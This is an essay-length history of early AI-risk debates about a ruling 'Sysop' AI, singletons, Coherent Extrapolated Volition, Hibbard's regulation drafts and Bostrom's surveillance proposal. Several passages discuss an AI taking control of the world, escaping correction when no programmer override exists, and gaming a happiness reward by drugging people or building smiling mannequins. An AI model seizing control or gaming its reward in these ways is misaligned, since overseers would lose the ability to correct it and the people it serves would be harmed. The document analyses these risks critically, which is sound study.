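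He asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He imagined a government implanting everyone with a chip that corrected their behaviour so they could not intentionally harm each other. He thought most people on the list would be outraged, and wanted to know why greater intelligence made the same coercion acceptable.

Yudkowsky told den Otter to ignore his instincts and compare two probabilities. If a thousand people became Powers and fought until one was left, each would have a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving, while a Sysop had at least a 30 per cent chance of working. When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky said he had made up the 30 per cent figure but would defend a range of 10 to 70 per cent.

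The other figure depends on the probability, s, that the group reaches a stable peace. Each member's chance is s + (1 − s)/1,000, so a 30 per cent chance of peace makes the two plans about equally good. Yudkowsky later allowed that a standoff between Powers might have a 20 to 40 per cent chance of being physically stable. But he was sure the group would never get that far, because the first person to upgrade would race ahead of the others. He may be right, but he was presenting a guess about an unknown technology as "simple, quantitative logic".

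Den Otter objected to being ruled himself, but he was much less worried about what he might do to those he left behind. He wrote that the uploaded minds would erase the rest of humanity if that was the most logical thing to do.

His best suggestion was to build between three and ten Sysops that would act only on a majority vote, like the computers on an airliner or the Space Shuttle, because "power corrupts" might apply beyond humans. Yudkowsky replied that it was a human prejudice to think a committee more reliable than an individual, and that using several minds with the same architecture was likely to cause trouble.

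Both men had a point. If three Sysops each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a dangerous fault, the chance that at least two are faulty is only 2.8 per cent. If they share a design, and therefore the fault, that chance remains 10 per cent. NASA had guarded against shared faults by giving the Shuttle a fifth computer with software written by a different company. Separate teams could also have built the Sysops, so that no single team chose everyone's protector, but neither man suggested this.

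### Earthweb

Alex Bokov wanted people to keep control collectively. In September 2000 he argued that Earthweb, the imagined network of markets, people and software, would be easier to build than a superintelligence, friendly to human goals by definition, and perhaps good enough to prevent a disaster. He signed the message with encryption software and added words meant to trigger Echelon, the electronic eavesdropping system run by the United States and its allies.

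The name Earthweb came from a novel by Marc Stiegler in which people bet on ideas, so that those who judge well gain influence. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, accepted that such a network could combine thousands of brilliant ideas, but each idea would still have to be small enough for one human mind to hold. He also doubted that betting could settle a question like Friendly AI. Bad bettors lose their money only after many rounds with clear results, and by then somebody would have built the AI. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that everyone would die, either.

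Yudkowsky's main objection was that a public network might find a good plan for stopping dangerous nanotechnology but be unable to make anyone follow it. Bokov replied that the same system for controlling matter could carry out the decisions of a market or of an AI. Yudkowsky answered that this was too much power for any human or group, "even (or especially) an entire planetary group of humans". He included himself, because he thought even benevolent people weren't smart enough to use it.

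By this point, Yudkowsky's distrust extended well beyond the state. A libertarian who distrusts officials usually wants ordinary people to decide instead, but Yudkowsky trusted neither with the final decision, which left it to the AI.

Samantha Atkins asked that month whether the Sysop would overrule people for their own good. She predicted that some people would find this unbearable and rebel, and asked how the Sysop would be "friendly" to them. A few days later she asked by what right a small "cabal" of builders would keep useful technology behind closed doors, and why its members thought they needed nobody else to check their work. She also feared that a protector would take away people's reasons to become wiser.

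Yudkowsky told her she was asking the wrong question: "The question is whether we can win." He said he had given up open source because people might misuse the AI's early stages, or at least cause economic upheaval. This is a real reason for secrecy, but it does not answer her. Even if a secret project won, it might still have had no right to decide for everyone else, and outsiders would have had no chance to find its mistakes beforehand.

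### Stable states

The argument resumed in August 2001 in a thread about American restrictions on stem-cell research. A member writing as "Reason" argued that a free society cannot survive, because it must either tolerate people who want to end freedom or suppress them and stop being free. Brian Atkins suggested the Sysop as a solution to this paradox.

Reason thought the Sysop would only move the coercion into a machine, which would have to change people's minds or block them whenever they drifted from liberty. He later called the scenario "wishful socialist central-planning type thinking". Brian Atkins replied that everyone would be absolutely free except to interfere with people who didn't want it, and that the Sysop would coerce only those who tried to coerce others. Most libertarians say the same of a minimal state, so this was a fair defence of the Sysop's rules, but it didn't address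 Reason's doubt about whether people could ever change the Sysop itself.

Anders Sandberg described the Sysop as an enlightened despot. He had criticised such rulers in a 1999 thread on politics, where he joked that playing the computer game *Civilization II* had taught him how frightening they can be. When Brian Atkins asked what stable state there could be apart from a Sysop or total death, Sandberg answered that "stable states are dead states". He preferred a society that kept growing and changing, in which disasters happen but people also develop countermeasures.

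Sandberg argued that a despot needs accurate information about what everyone wants, which no human can collect. An omniscient AI would have to process about as much information as the whole society, and keep growing as society became more complex, until society spent most of its resources monitoring itself. Max More made a similar argument for prices over planners. Sandberg also argued that some threats are undecidable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, and a similar proof shows that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever do something harmful. A Sysop would have to accept some of these risks or forbid everything it could not check.

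Brian Atkins answered that the Sysop could simulate whatever it encountered and remember the result. Simulation does not solve Turing's problem, because a program that has behaved well for a million steps may do harm on the next. But a Sysop that controlled the hardware could let a program run and block any harmful act it attempted. Sandberg's argument is stronger against harm that builds up from many acts that each look innocent.

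Atkins also compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. A Sysop limited in this way would avoid much of the information problem, since preventing violence takes less knowledge than running an economy. But Americans can amend their constitution themselves, while under the rules Atkins had described, people who wanted to remove the Sysop had to persuade it first.

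Sandberg's alternative also had a weakness, because people can learn from a disaster only if some of them survive it, and nothing naturally limits the size of disasters in a system that is always close to breaking down. He knew this, but questioned whether any technology was really so instantly devastating. The disagreement therefore depended on whether defences can usually keep up with attacks. Sandberg's open future is likely to be short if they can't, but if they can, a ruler of everything is a dreadful thing to accept for the sake of safety.

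### A less offensive name

Atkins told Sandberg that the institute had already removed nearly all mention of the Sysop from its website and now wrote about a "Transition Guide". Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer, was also looking for a better word. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted that December, he suggested Monitor, Custodian, Protector and Steward. He thought Steward was the least offensive, but he still found the idea itself "rather offensive" under any name.

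Yudkowsky objected that nearly all these words implied political or moral authority, and wanted a neutral term that described only what the thing did. In Gordon Worley's "Unix" version, the rules would work like laws of nature, with no conscious mind behind them. Yudkowsky saw some merit in this version because people would find it less frightening, but he also thought it less plausible.

Robert Bradbury, another Extropian, had written of "overlord(s)" who would grant favours, and of "court politics". On 6 December 2001 Yudkowsky told the list to "consider the Sysop Scenario junked", saying he could not explain the idea to a substantial minority of people, including "Extropian Elders". A few hours later Bradbury conceded that the word "Sysop" invited human-centred bias. He suggested "intelligent substrate" instead, something like the biosphere, although he did not find the biosphere entirely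 benign either.

Yudkowsky dropped the scenario because it distracted people from Friendly AI, not because he had found a mistake in it, and he still thought a Friendly AI might choose it. His description of it had changed over the previous two years. In March 2000 he wanted den Otter to support building a Sysop, and that September he was still proposing to build one. By March 2001 he presented it as a prediction about what a Friendly AI would decide for itself. This made the project sound less like a plan to install a ruler, but people would have no more say if the AI appointed itself than if its builders appointed it.

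The debate continued on SL4 the next day. Brian Atkins said that the institute was building only a mind with a low risk of being unfriendly, not a Sysop, and that the mind would decide what to become. Jeff Bone, who supported the project, pointed out that fear after the attacks of 11 September was already costing Americans civil liberties. He thought it might be dangerous to ask a Power to make the world safe, since people disagree about what safety means.

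### Suspicion as an instinct

Yudkowsky replied to all these comparisons that people are right to distrust human rulers but wrong to extend that distrust to every possible mind. Humans evolved in competition with one another, and those who gained power often used it for themselves and their relatives, so people learned to expect this of anyone above them. An AI would not share that evolutionary history. He told den Otter that transhumanists opposed government because it had historically failed, and that an omniscient AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to lust after women. People do not feel oppressed by gravity, and he thought a superintelligence with no wish to boss them around could be just as impartial.

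Yudkowsky was right that a machine need not love power just because people do, though this applies less neatly to current language models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing and can pick up human habits from it. But a machine could take control without loving power. Den Otter had argued that any mind with a goal has to survive to achieve it, and that surviving means controlling its surroundings, including other minds. Yudkowsky answered that destroying people to protect them would be stupid. That is true if the AI's goal really is to protect people, but the reply fails if its makers get the goal slightly wrong.

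None of this addresses the humans who choose the AI's goals. Den Otter had imagined simple Sysops that answered fully to an uploaded person. Yudkowsky replied that if he could safely build one of those, he could build one that protected humanity, because whom the Sysop answers to "does not affect whether or not it works". His point was about engineering, but it also implies that a Sysop that works for everyone could work equally well for one man, a company or a government. Everything he said about corruptible rulers then applies to whoever builds it.

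Eugene Leitl said in June 2002 that he feared a very small group would write down what it took to be the consensus and impose it through a "despot proxy". Yudkowsky answered that the AI would learn how its programmers reasoned about morality, leave out anything peculiar to them, and absorb the principle that they counted for no more than anybody else.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave the example of somebody telling the AI that people whose surnames begin with P should count for half as much as others. He expected most people to reject this unless they heard a reason that did not depend on who was speaking, which "I'd be happier that way" does. An AI that had learned to think this way would also reject its own programmer's prejudices.

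This is a good answer from someone who means to build the AI fairly, but Leitl had little reason to accept it, because only the builders could ensure that the AI learned this way, and he distrusted them. Yudkowsky had also decided in 2000 against a "programmer override", a way for the AI's makers to overrule it. He thought the anxiety such a plan would cause outweighed the danger of going without one. Without an override, the makers could not use it to rule, but they also could not use it to correct a mistake.

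### The singleton

By the time of the quarrel with Leitl, Yudkowsky was also using the word "singleton", which fits his wish for a neutral term better than any of Broderick's suggestions. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom wrote that in a singleton, the one agency at the top must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. Both a democratic world government and a dictatorship would qualify. The Sysop would have been one kind of singleton, although Yudkowsky told Leitl that a Friendly AI need not become one.

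Bostrom thought a singleton could be good or bad. It could end arms races and solve other problems that rival powers cannot solve separately, but if it went wrong, the whole civilisation would go wrong with it. This view keeps the sound part of den Otter's fear without assuming that every ruler behaves like a tribal chief. The definition also covers both governments and AIs, so anyone who uses it can ask who controls them and whether anybody can correct them. But it does not explain how to get a good singleton, and a bad one could suppress every attempt to replace it.

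### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) was Yudkowsky's most developed attempt to keep the programmers from becoming the tyrants. He proposed that the first superintelligence work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed.

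He explained the "extrapolated" part with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred would give him box B. This is easy to accept when the choice is about a diamond, but applied to religion or family life it becomes what Samantha Atkins feared, a machine that overrides people's choices because it knows better.

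Several provisions limited the programmers' power. The AI would consult all of humanity and give the programmers' wishes no extra weight. Less disagreement would be needed to block an action than agreement to authorise one, which would offer minorities some protection. Yudkowsky also considered letting one person look at the likely outcome and veto it, but not change it. He wanted to avoid hijacking humanity's future or giving people a motive to fight over who programmed the AI.

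With these provisions, Yudkowsky conceded much of what Leitl and Samantha Atkins had argued, whether or not he had them in mind. He no longer relied on the makers' good intentions and wanted the design itself to keep their wishes out. But the makers would still decide whose minds to include, how to "improve" those people's wishes and how much agreement to require, and small changes in any of these could produce a different future. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the makers had done this honestly. The provisions also bind only developers who adopt them, so a company that wanted a superintelligence to obey its managers could leave the provisions out.

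## Who warned that companies would set AI's values, and what was the answer?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave the clearest early warning that companies would choose the values of the most powerful AIs. He published it in May 2003, a year before Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Hibbard wanted a public movement and government regulation to stop companies from making that choice. Yudkowsky answered that anyone skilled enough to give an AI the values they intended would not choose selfish ones, so the real danger was an accident. The two men argued for three weeks on SL4 and on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work).

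### Hibbard's critique

In the policy section of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had relied on the brightest researchers to make AI safe. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error and wrote that history teaches "the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". He expected AIs to learn by reinforcement, which means that a machine tries things and repeats whatever earns it a reward. Whoever defines the reward therefore has a large say in what the machine will want. His argument went like this:

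1. Superhuman AI will change who has power in society. Rich and powerful institutions will realise this and try to steer it to protect their positions.
2. Individual researchers will have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them will want AI to serve everyone. But wealthy organisations will get those ideas by reading the published research, hiring the researchers or buying their work. A government may simply seize it.
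3. The strongest AIs will not run on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. They will run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" that only wealthy organisations can own.
4. The owners, not the researchers, will decide what earns a reward. Companies will choose profit, and governments will choose political and military power.
5. Only a strong public movement can get governments to make these organisations protect everybody's interests. The rules will need an agency that monitors AI development and enforces them.

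Hibbard also found a loophole in the institute's guidelines. They used words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so the programmers or the AI had to work out what those words meant. A company could follow the guidelines exactly and still define "good" as whatever benefited its shareholders.

The first three steps are ordinary economics and do not depend on any theory of how an AI thinks. Yudkowsky attacked the fourth, which is weaker because owners can give an AI their values only if somebody knows how.

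### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that history also taught people not to trust "the good intentions and competence of governments". He wrote that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem was people doing it by accident.

He thought a properly designed AI would understand moral improvement as well as people do and would represent the whole species, so its makers would have nothing to fight over. A builder who could give an AI any values at all could give it fair ones. He found it hard to believe that anyone with that skill would use it for something as "small and mean" as profit or military power. Anyone who tried without that skill would be committing suicide, because the AI would not do what they thought they had asked.

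But a builder who knows how to be fair may not want to be. Yudkowsky was guessing about the character of experts, and there is little support for his guess in other sciences. Physicists with a deep understanding of their subject built hydrogen bombs for rival governments. People can also understand morality without acting on it, as a good con artist understands honesty, so it would not have been enough for Yudkowsky to answer that nobody can teach a machine morality without understanding it.

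Yudkowsky had a stronger case about accidents. Suppose *a* is the probability that the builders can make an AI want what they intend, and *g* is the probability that builders who can do this will intend something good for everyone. Leaving luck aside, the chance of a good outcome is *a* × *g*. If *a* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5, that chance is 5 per cent, and doubling either number raises it to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky worked on *a* and treated *g* as nearly 1, while Hibbard worked mostly on *g*. Even if Yudkowsky was right that *a* was much smaller, the chance of a good outcome still depended on *g*.

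Yudkowsky listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected all of them. Hibbard (2003) answered in the same thread the next day:

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term" |
| Everyone has much the same designs, so power depends on computing | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will learn the essential ones |
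| AIs improve gradually, and no first AI races ahead | He did not know where Yudkowsky had got this |
| Anyone can reliably give an AI any values | He had never called safe AI easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | People already expect this of them with nuclear power |
| Owners' choices matter enough to society to be worth a vote | AIs built for profit may empower their owners "at everyone else's expense" |

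The nuclear comparison supports Hibbard's case less than he thought. Inspectors know what makes a reactor melt down and can check a design for it, but in 2003 nobody knew what would make an AI dangerous or how to check a design for it. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researchers already understood enough to have written them. But governments also control who may have uranium, which they can do without judging a reactor's design.

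Yudkowsky's reply shows that he saw the danger Hibbard described but considered it outside his subject. He wrote that programs "owned by powerful organizations" might have major social effects, but if they could not rapidly improve themselves, they were not the kind of AI he worried about. In that case, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

### Hibbard's draft regulation

Later that month, Hibbard (2003) set out three choices: ban AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought a ban was impossible, and he put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe at "close to 1.0", which is far more confidence than his argument supports. But he thought regulation would be counterproductive until machines showed real intelligence, which he expected to take decades. He expected the Singularity to come years or decades after that.

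On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met. He asked Hibbard to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. The request was fair, because it is easy to call for regulation without saying what it should be.

Three days later Hibbard (2003) produced a draft, though he admitted having no experience of politics or law enforcement. It would require any machine that learned and could perform at least N operations per second to start with human happiness as its only reward. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. He guessed that N should be 10¹⁵, about 25 times the speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Harmless programs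 that needed more speed could apply for an exemption.

In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Hibbard modelled it on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and wanted outside experts to review competing designs. To catch anyone else trying to build one, he proposed putting a control in every chip faster than N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000. The control would stop the chips from working in large clusters unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up international inspections like those for nuclear technology.

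The looser version would let the government license other projects as well. Inspectors would work inside the design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the AI followed the rule.

Hibbard listed several developments that could undermine his plan. For example, somebody might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire a team of geniuses. He also said he opposed a similar scheme to build copyright protection into every chip. The cypherpunks would have liked his plan no better, because, like Clipper, it put a government control inside other people's hardware.

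### Happy mannequins

Yudkowsky objected to the happiness reward in remarks that Hibbard (2003) quoted the next day. He wrote that an AI could satisfy it by drugging everyone, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. He argued that the reward would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people, and by then nobody could stop the AI.

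Hibbard replied that an intelligent AI would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, enough food, freedom and meaningful work. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

Yudkowsky was right about this. An AI may know exactly which objects are dolls and still make more of them if its reward counts their smiles. Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, so he did not want a doll, but his rule gave the AI no goal beyond such signs. In a reply that Yudkowsky quotes in his essay *Magical Categories*, Hibbard later protested that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than a person does and would not be fooled by tiny pictures of smiley faces. But somebody has to train the recogniser before the superintelligence exists, using examples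 from a world that contains no such pictures.

In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard in June 2006 that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had published his mistakes. Hibbard kept working on the problem. According to his list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour won a prize from the Singularity Institute in 2012, and that December he became a research associate at its successor.

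The mannequin objection does not apply to the other half of Hibbard's draft. A government could license large computers, inspect the projects that use them and require reports without telling anybody to reward an AI for smiles. Yudkowsky also named a specific rule, writing that if he were given to passing regulations, which he was not, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement design because it was "invariably fatal". Hibbard answered that such a ban would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence. Yudkowsky was joking, but if he was right about the design, banning it would have been a partial answer to his own challenge.

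Choosing the number was harder than Hibbard expected. He thought chips would stop getting faster at about 10¹² operations per second, but consumer graphics cards reached that speed in 2008, so under his original numbers inspectors would now be investigating people who play video games. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in AI work.

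The European Union's AI Act later set a similar threshold, but based it on the total number of operations used to train a model rather than the machine's speed. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. Hibbard's smallest regulated machine would have needed over 300 years to do that many. A government can therefore write an enforceable rule about powerful AI, although nobody yet knows how much the EU's rule improves safety.

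According to *regulation and ai risk*, an overview on the website LessWrong, several later authors called for regulation without giving much detail. The overview also cites a 2015 argument that regulation would give a speed advantage to any project willing to evade it. Hibbard had anticipated that objection in 2003. He thought evaders would lose time too, because they would have to hide their large computers and clever staff.

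### Trusting the public

By 2003 the argument had turned to whether ordinary people should have any say. Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. In 2000 she had asked by what right a small cabal of builders would decide for everyone, so she now seemed to trust neither the builders nor the public.

Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said people would have to decide "whether they trust their elected representatives or the SIAI". Hibbard later added to his critique that this contempt for ordinary people reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

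Yudkowsky's point about competence was sensible, and Hibbard's draft was a good example of a well-meant rule that could have gone badly wrong. But Hibbard argued that people resist changes that others force on them, and that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe future for it should also ask for its consent. His argument didn't depend on voters understanding AI, because knowing far more than the public about a technology doesn't give experts the right to impose it.

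### The state as owner

The strict version of Hibbard's proposal would give a government the only powerful AI, even though he had argued that governments would give their AIs values of political and military power. He relied on an aggressive public movement to keep that government honest.

Hibbard knew that the state might behave badly. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he predicted that if the Singularity Institute built a true AI first, the US government would take over the project and threaten the staff with prison. He compared this to the case of George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and received a secrecy order. The government soon withdrew the order after protests, so the case also supports Hibbard's faith in public pressure.

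Eric Drexler had already given a reason why public pressure might stop working. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he argued that even brutal states had needed people because their power depended on human labour, but that AI and self-copying machines could do that work instead. Totalitarian states had killed millions of their own people even while they needed workers, and Drexler feared that they might get rid of people altogether once they no longer needed them. He wanted democracies to stay ahead of such states in developing the technology.

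Drexler was writing about states, but the same reasoning applies to a company. A company whose machines do all the work would have nothing to fear from a strike. It would still need customers, and it would have to obey the law as long as the government was stronger.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, came closer to naming private owners. He listed about twenty dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, including a repressive world regime. He suggested that a small group could create such a regime by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals. The future might then reflect only the peculiar values of the machine's owners or designers, and "owners" includes companies as well as governments. Bostrom wrote this a year before Hibbard's critique, but he gave the idea only a few sentences and did not discuss what might lead a company to create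 such a regime.

Stuart Armstrong, who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, discussed both companies and governments on SL4 in May 2008. In *Slow-fast singularity*, Armstrong (2008) imagined a period when AIs smarter than humans improve slowly but might suddenly race ahead at any time. He wrote that if the law let companies compete within limits, AI companies would become rich and "distort legislation in their favour". Once many of them were ignoring a rule, there would be pressure to change it. One group might also rush ahead with an AI whose ethics it had written for its own benefit, because the rewards would be so great.

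Armstrong also considered having the government lease out AIs that all had the same moral code, but companies could still influence the government, and countries with the loosest rules would gain an advantage. He preferred a single AI that could delete any other, though he admitted that it would be hard to design and to protect from tampering.

His point about lobbying is a better objection to Hibbard than anything in Yudkowsky's replies. Hibbard wanted regulation because wealthy organisations would pursue their own interests, but those organisations would also use their wealth to influence the regulators. He meant his public movement to outweigh them, but campaigners have to keep people interested for decades to match what a company can do by employing lobbyists.

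### The Singularity Summit

In May 2006 Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program and the Singularity Institute held the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky (2006) had announced it to the Extropians the month before in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Three days before it opened, Hibbard (2006) complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that none of the speakers seemed likely to support regulating intelligent machines.

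Hibbard had read the speakers' statements and some of their work. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, supported rules for biotechnology and nanotechnology but doubted that they would work for AI. Bostrom had also written about regulating those technologies, and Hibbard hoped he would now discuss AI. Yudkowsky opposed regulation altogether. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit all the radical new technologies, so the organisers had not shut out people who wanted restrictions. But the programme had no advocate for regulating AI without banning it.

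Hibbard thought James Hughes, a sociologist unrelated to the cypherpunk movement's Eric Hughes, was the obvious person to fill that gap. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), James Hughes had argued that democratic governments should make human enhancement safe and widely available. *Trans-Human Expressway*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the book "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded".

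Somebody else suggested Hibbard as another obvious choice. Hughes (2006) replied the same day and added Gary Marchant, who had written about how well global regulation of genetics and nanotechnology could work. Hughes agreed that people discussing superintelligence had paid too little attention to regulation. His reason was partly tactical, because he expected calls for a complete ban and thought transhumanists should first propose moderate rules to reduce the risks of "hostile uses of AI, or runaway AI". Those risks include deliberate abuse as well as accidents, but he did not mention companies.

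That afternoon Hibbard also e-mailed the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asking whether the Singularity Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world "before governments have time to react". If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce Yudkowsky's design except through government action?

Yudkowsky's other option was to persuade other developers to adopt his design, as he had recommended in 2001. But persuasion works only on people who want a fair AI or come to want one. It could not stop a company that understood the design but preferred an AI that obeyed its managers, which was the case Hibbard had been asking about for three years.

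### The five-billion-dollar computer

Hibbard's forecast about money has come true. When he wrote about five-billion-dollar computers, the Earth Simulator had cost a few hundred million. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI.

Some of that money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. But Hibbard's $5 billion is about $9 billion in 2026 dollars, so $100 billion would buy 11 of his computers.

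Hibbard was also largely right about who would own the machines. In 2005 he named Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government as competitors that the Singularity Institute could not match. Google and Microsoft are now among the biggest spenders on AI. The other leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, started much smaller, but they too came to depend on wealthy investors and enormous data centres. Hibbard also predicted that the dangerous AIs would be able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to these companies' models.

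The evidence on values is more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, and neither document simply tells the model to maximise profit. The companies earn money when people find a model useful and trust it, so their interests and the public's often overlap. But the companies wrote these documents and can change them, which is the power Hibbard said they would have.

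In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said he thought the largest computers were dangerous because people with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might create AI by brute force, without understanding it. This was a good prediction, since companies have built their models largely by adding computing power and data, and their engineers can explain only part of how the models work. Yudkowsky had also expected that only people with a deep understanding of morality could make an AI serve their purposes, and that such people would be too wise to do it selfishly. But the engineers can steer the models well enough for companies to sell them, without that understanding.

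## Did the early AI risk writers go on fearing state surveillance?

Some did, but the two most influential came to think states might need much more power to prevent a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that civilisation might survive certain inventions only if governments could monitor everyone all the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had once planned to evade AI regulation, now wants an international treaty to halt advanced AI development, enforced by air strikes if necessary. Wei Dai also favours a long pause and worries about who will hold power afterwards. Max More, Perry Metzger and Robin Hanson have stayed closer to the old Extropian distrust of central control.

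Their politics in the 1990s predict these positions only loosely. Their expectations of new technology are a better guide, because those who think it could end civilisation have mostly accepted more state power. Yudkowsky clearly changed his mind. Bostrom is a weaker example of a change of mind, since he had already written in 2006 that a singleton could be good or bad.

### The urn of inventions

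In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one only by luck.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard could have made one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics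 departments, the expelled students will try to guess the reason, and some will succeed. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, a few cities are destroyed, and governments might then confiscate glass, pay informers, raid homes and execute people on the spot.

He cites the US government's failure to block strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s as an example of how hard it is to suppress knowledge. The cypherpunks had welcomed that failure, but it also suggests that the recipe for a black ball would get out.

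Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

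- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly support it.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Most are fairly self-interested, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

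He describes four ways in which a world like this could be vulnerable:

| Type | Example | Why disaster follows | Bostrom's main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Almost anyone can destroy a city, and a few people want to | Governments monitor individuals and intervene |
| 2a | Nuclear powers that cannot protect their weapons from a surprise attack | Each has a reason to strike first | A global authority enforces disarmament |
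| 2b | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees | Billions of people each gain a little by adding to the harm | A global authority makes every country cut emissions |
| 0 | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | Responsible people overlook a hidden risk | None that is reliable, though more caution may help |

Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligence as type 2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Watching ordinary citizens would do little to solve this problem, and he thinks better domestic surveillance could even make conflicts between states worse.

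His case for mass surveillance therefore depends mainly on type 1. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die, and making people kinder would not help much either. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take one with a terrible virus or hundreds with bombs. Suppose the number could fall anywhere in a span of *k* factors of ten, with each factor equally likely. Halving the residual covers log₁₀2, or about 0.3, of one factor, so the chance of disaster falls by about 0.3/*k*. That is 10 percentage points if *k* is 3 and 5 points if *k* is 6.

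### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what stopping these people might take. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI looks for suspicious behaviour. If it finds any, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and other people watch the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.

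Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. The $140 is the price at which the scheme becomes affordable, and he does not claim that anyone could build it for that. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it would have come to about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, so his figure works only if one adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The world economy has since grown enough to bring the share just under 1 per cent without the adjustment. At that price, money would not be much of an obstacle, and Bostrom thinks lower crime might save more than the system costs.

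The scheme would also make encryption, the cypherpunks' main defence, useless. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break any ciphers, because they could watch what people type. Alice could encrypt her question, send it through three remailers and pay with a blinded coin, but the camera around her neck would still record her typing it.

Governments might also imprison suspected plotters before they attack. Bostrom suggests, without recommending it, that after the loss of a few great cities the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, catching all 8,000 or so worldwide at that ratio would mean imprisoning some 800,000 innocent people.

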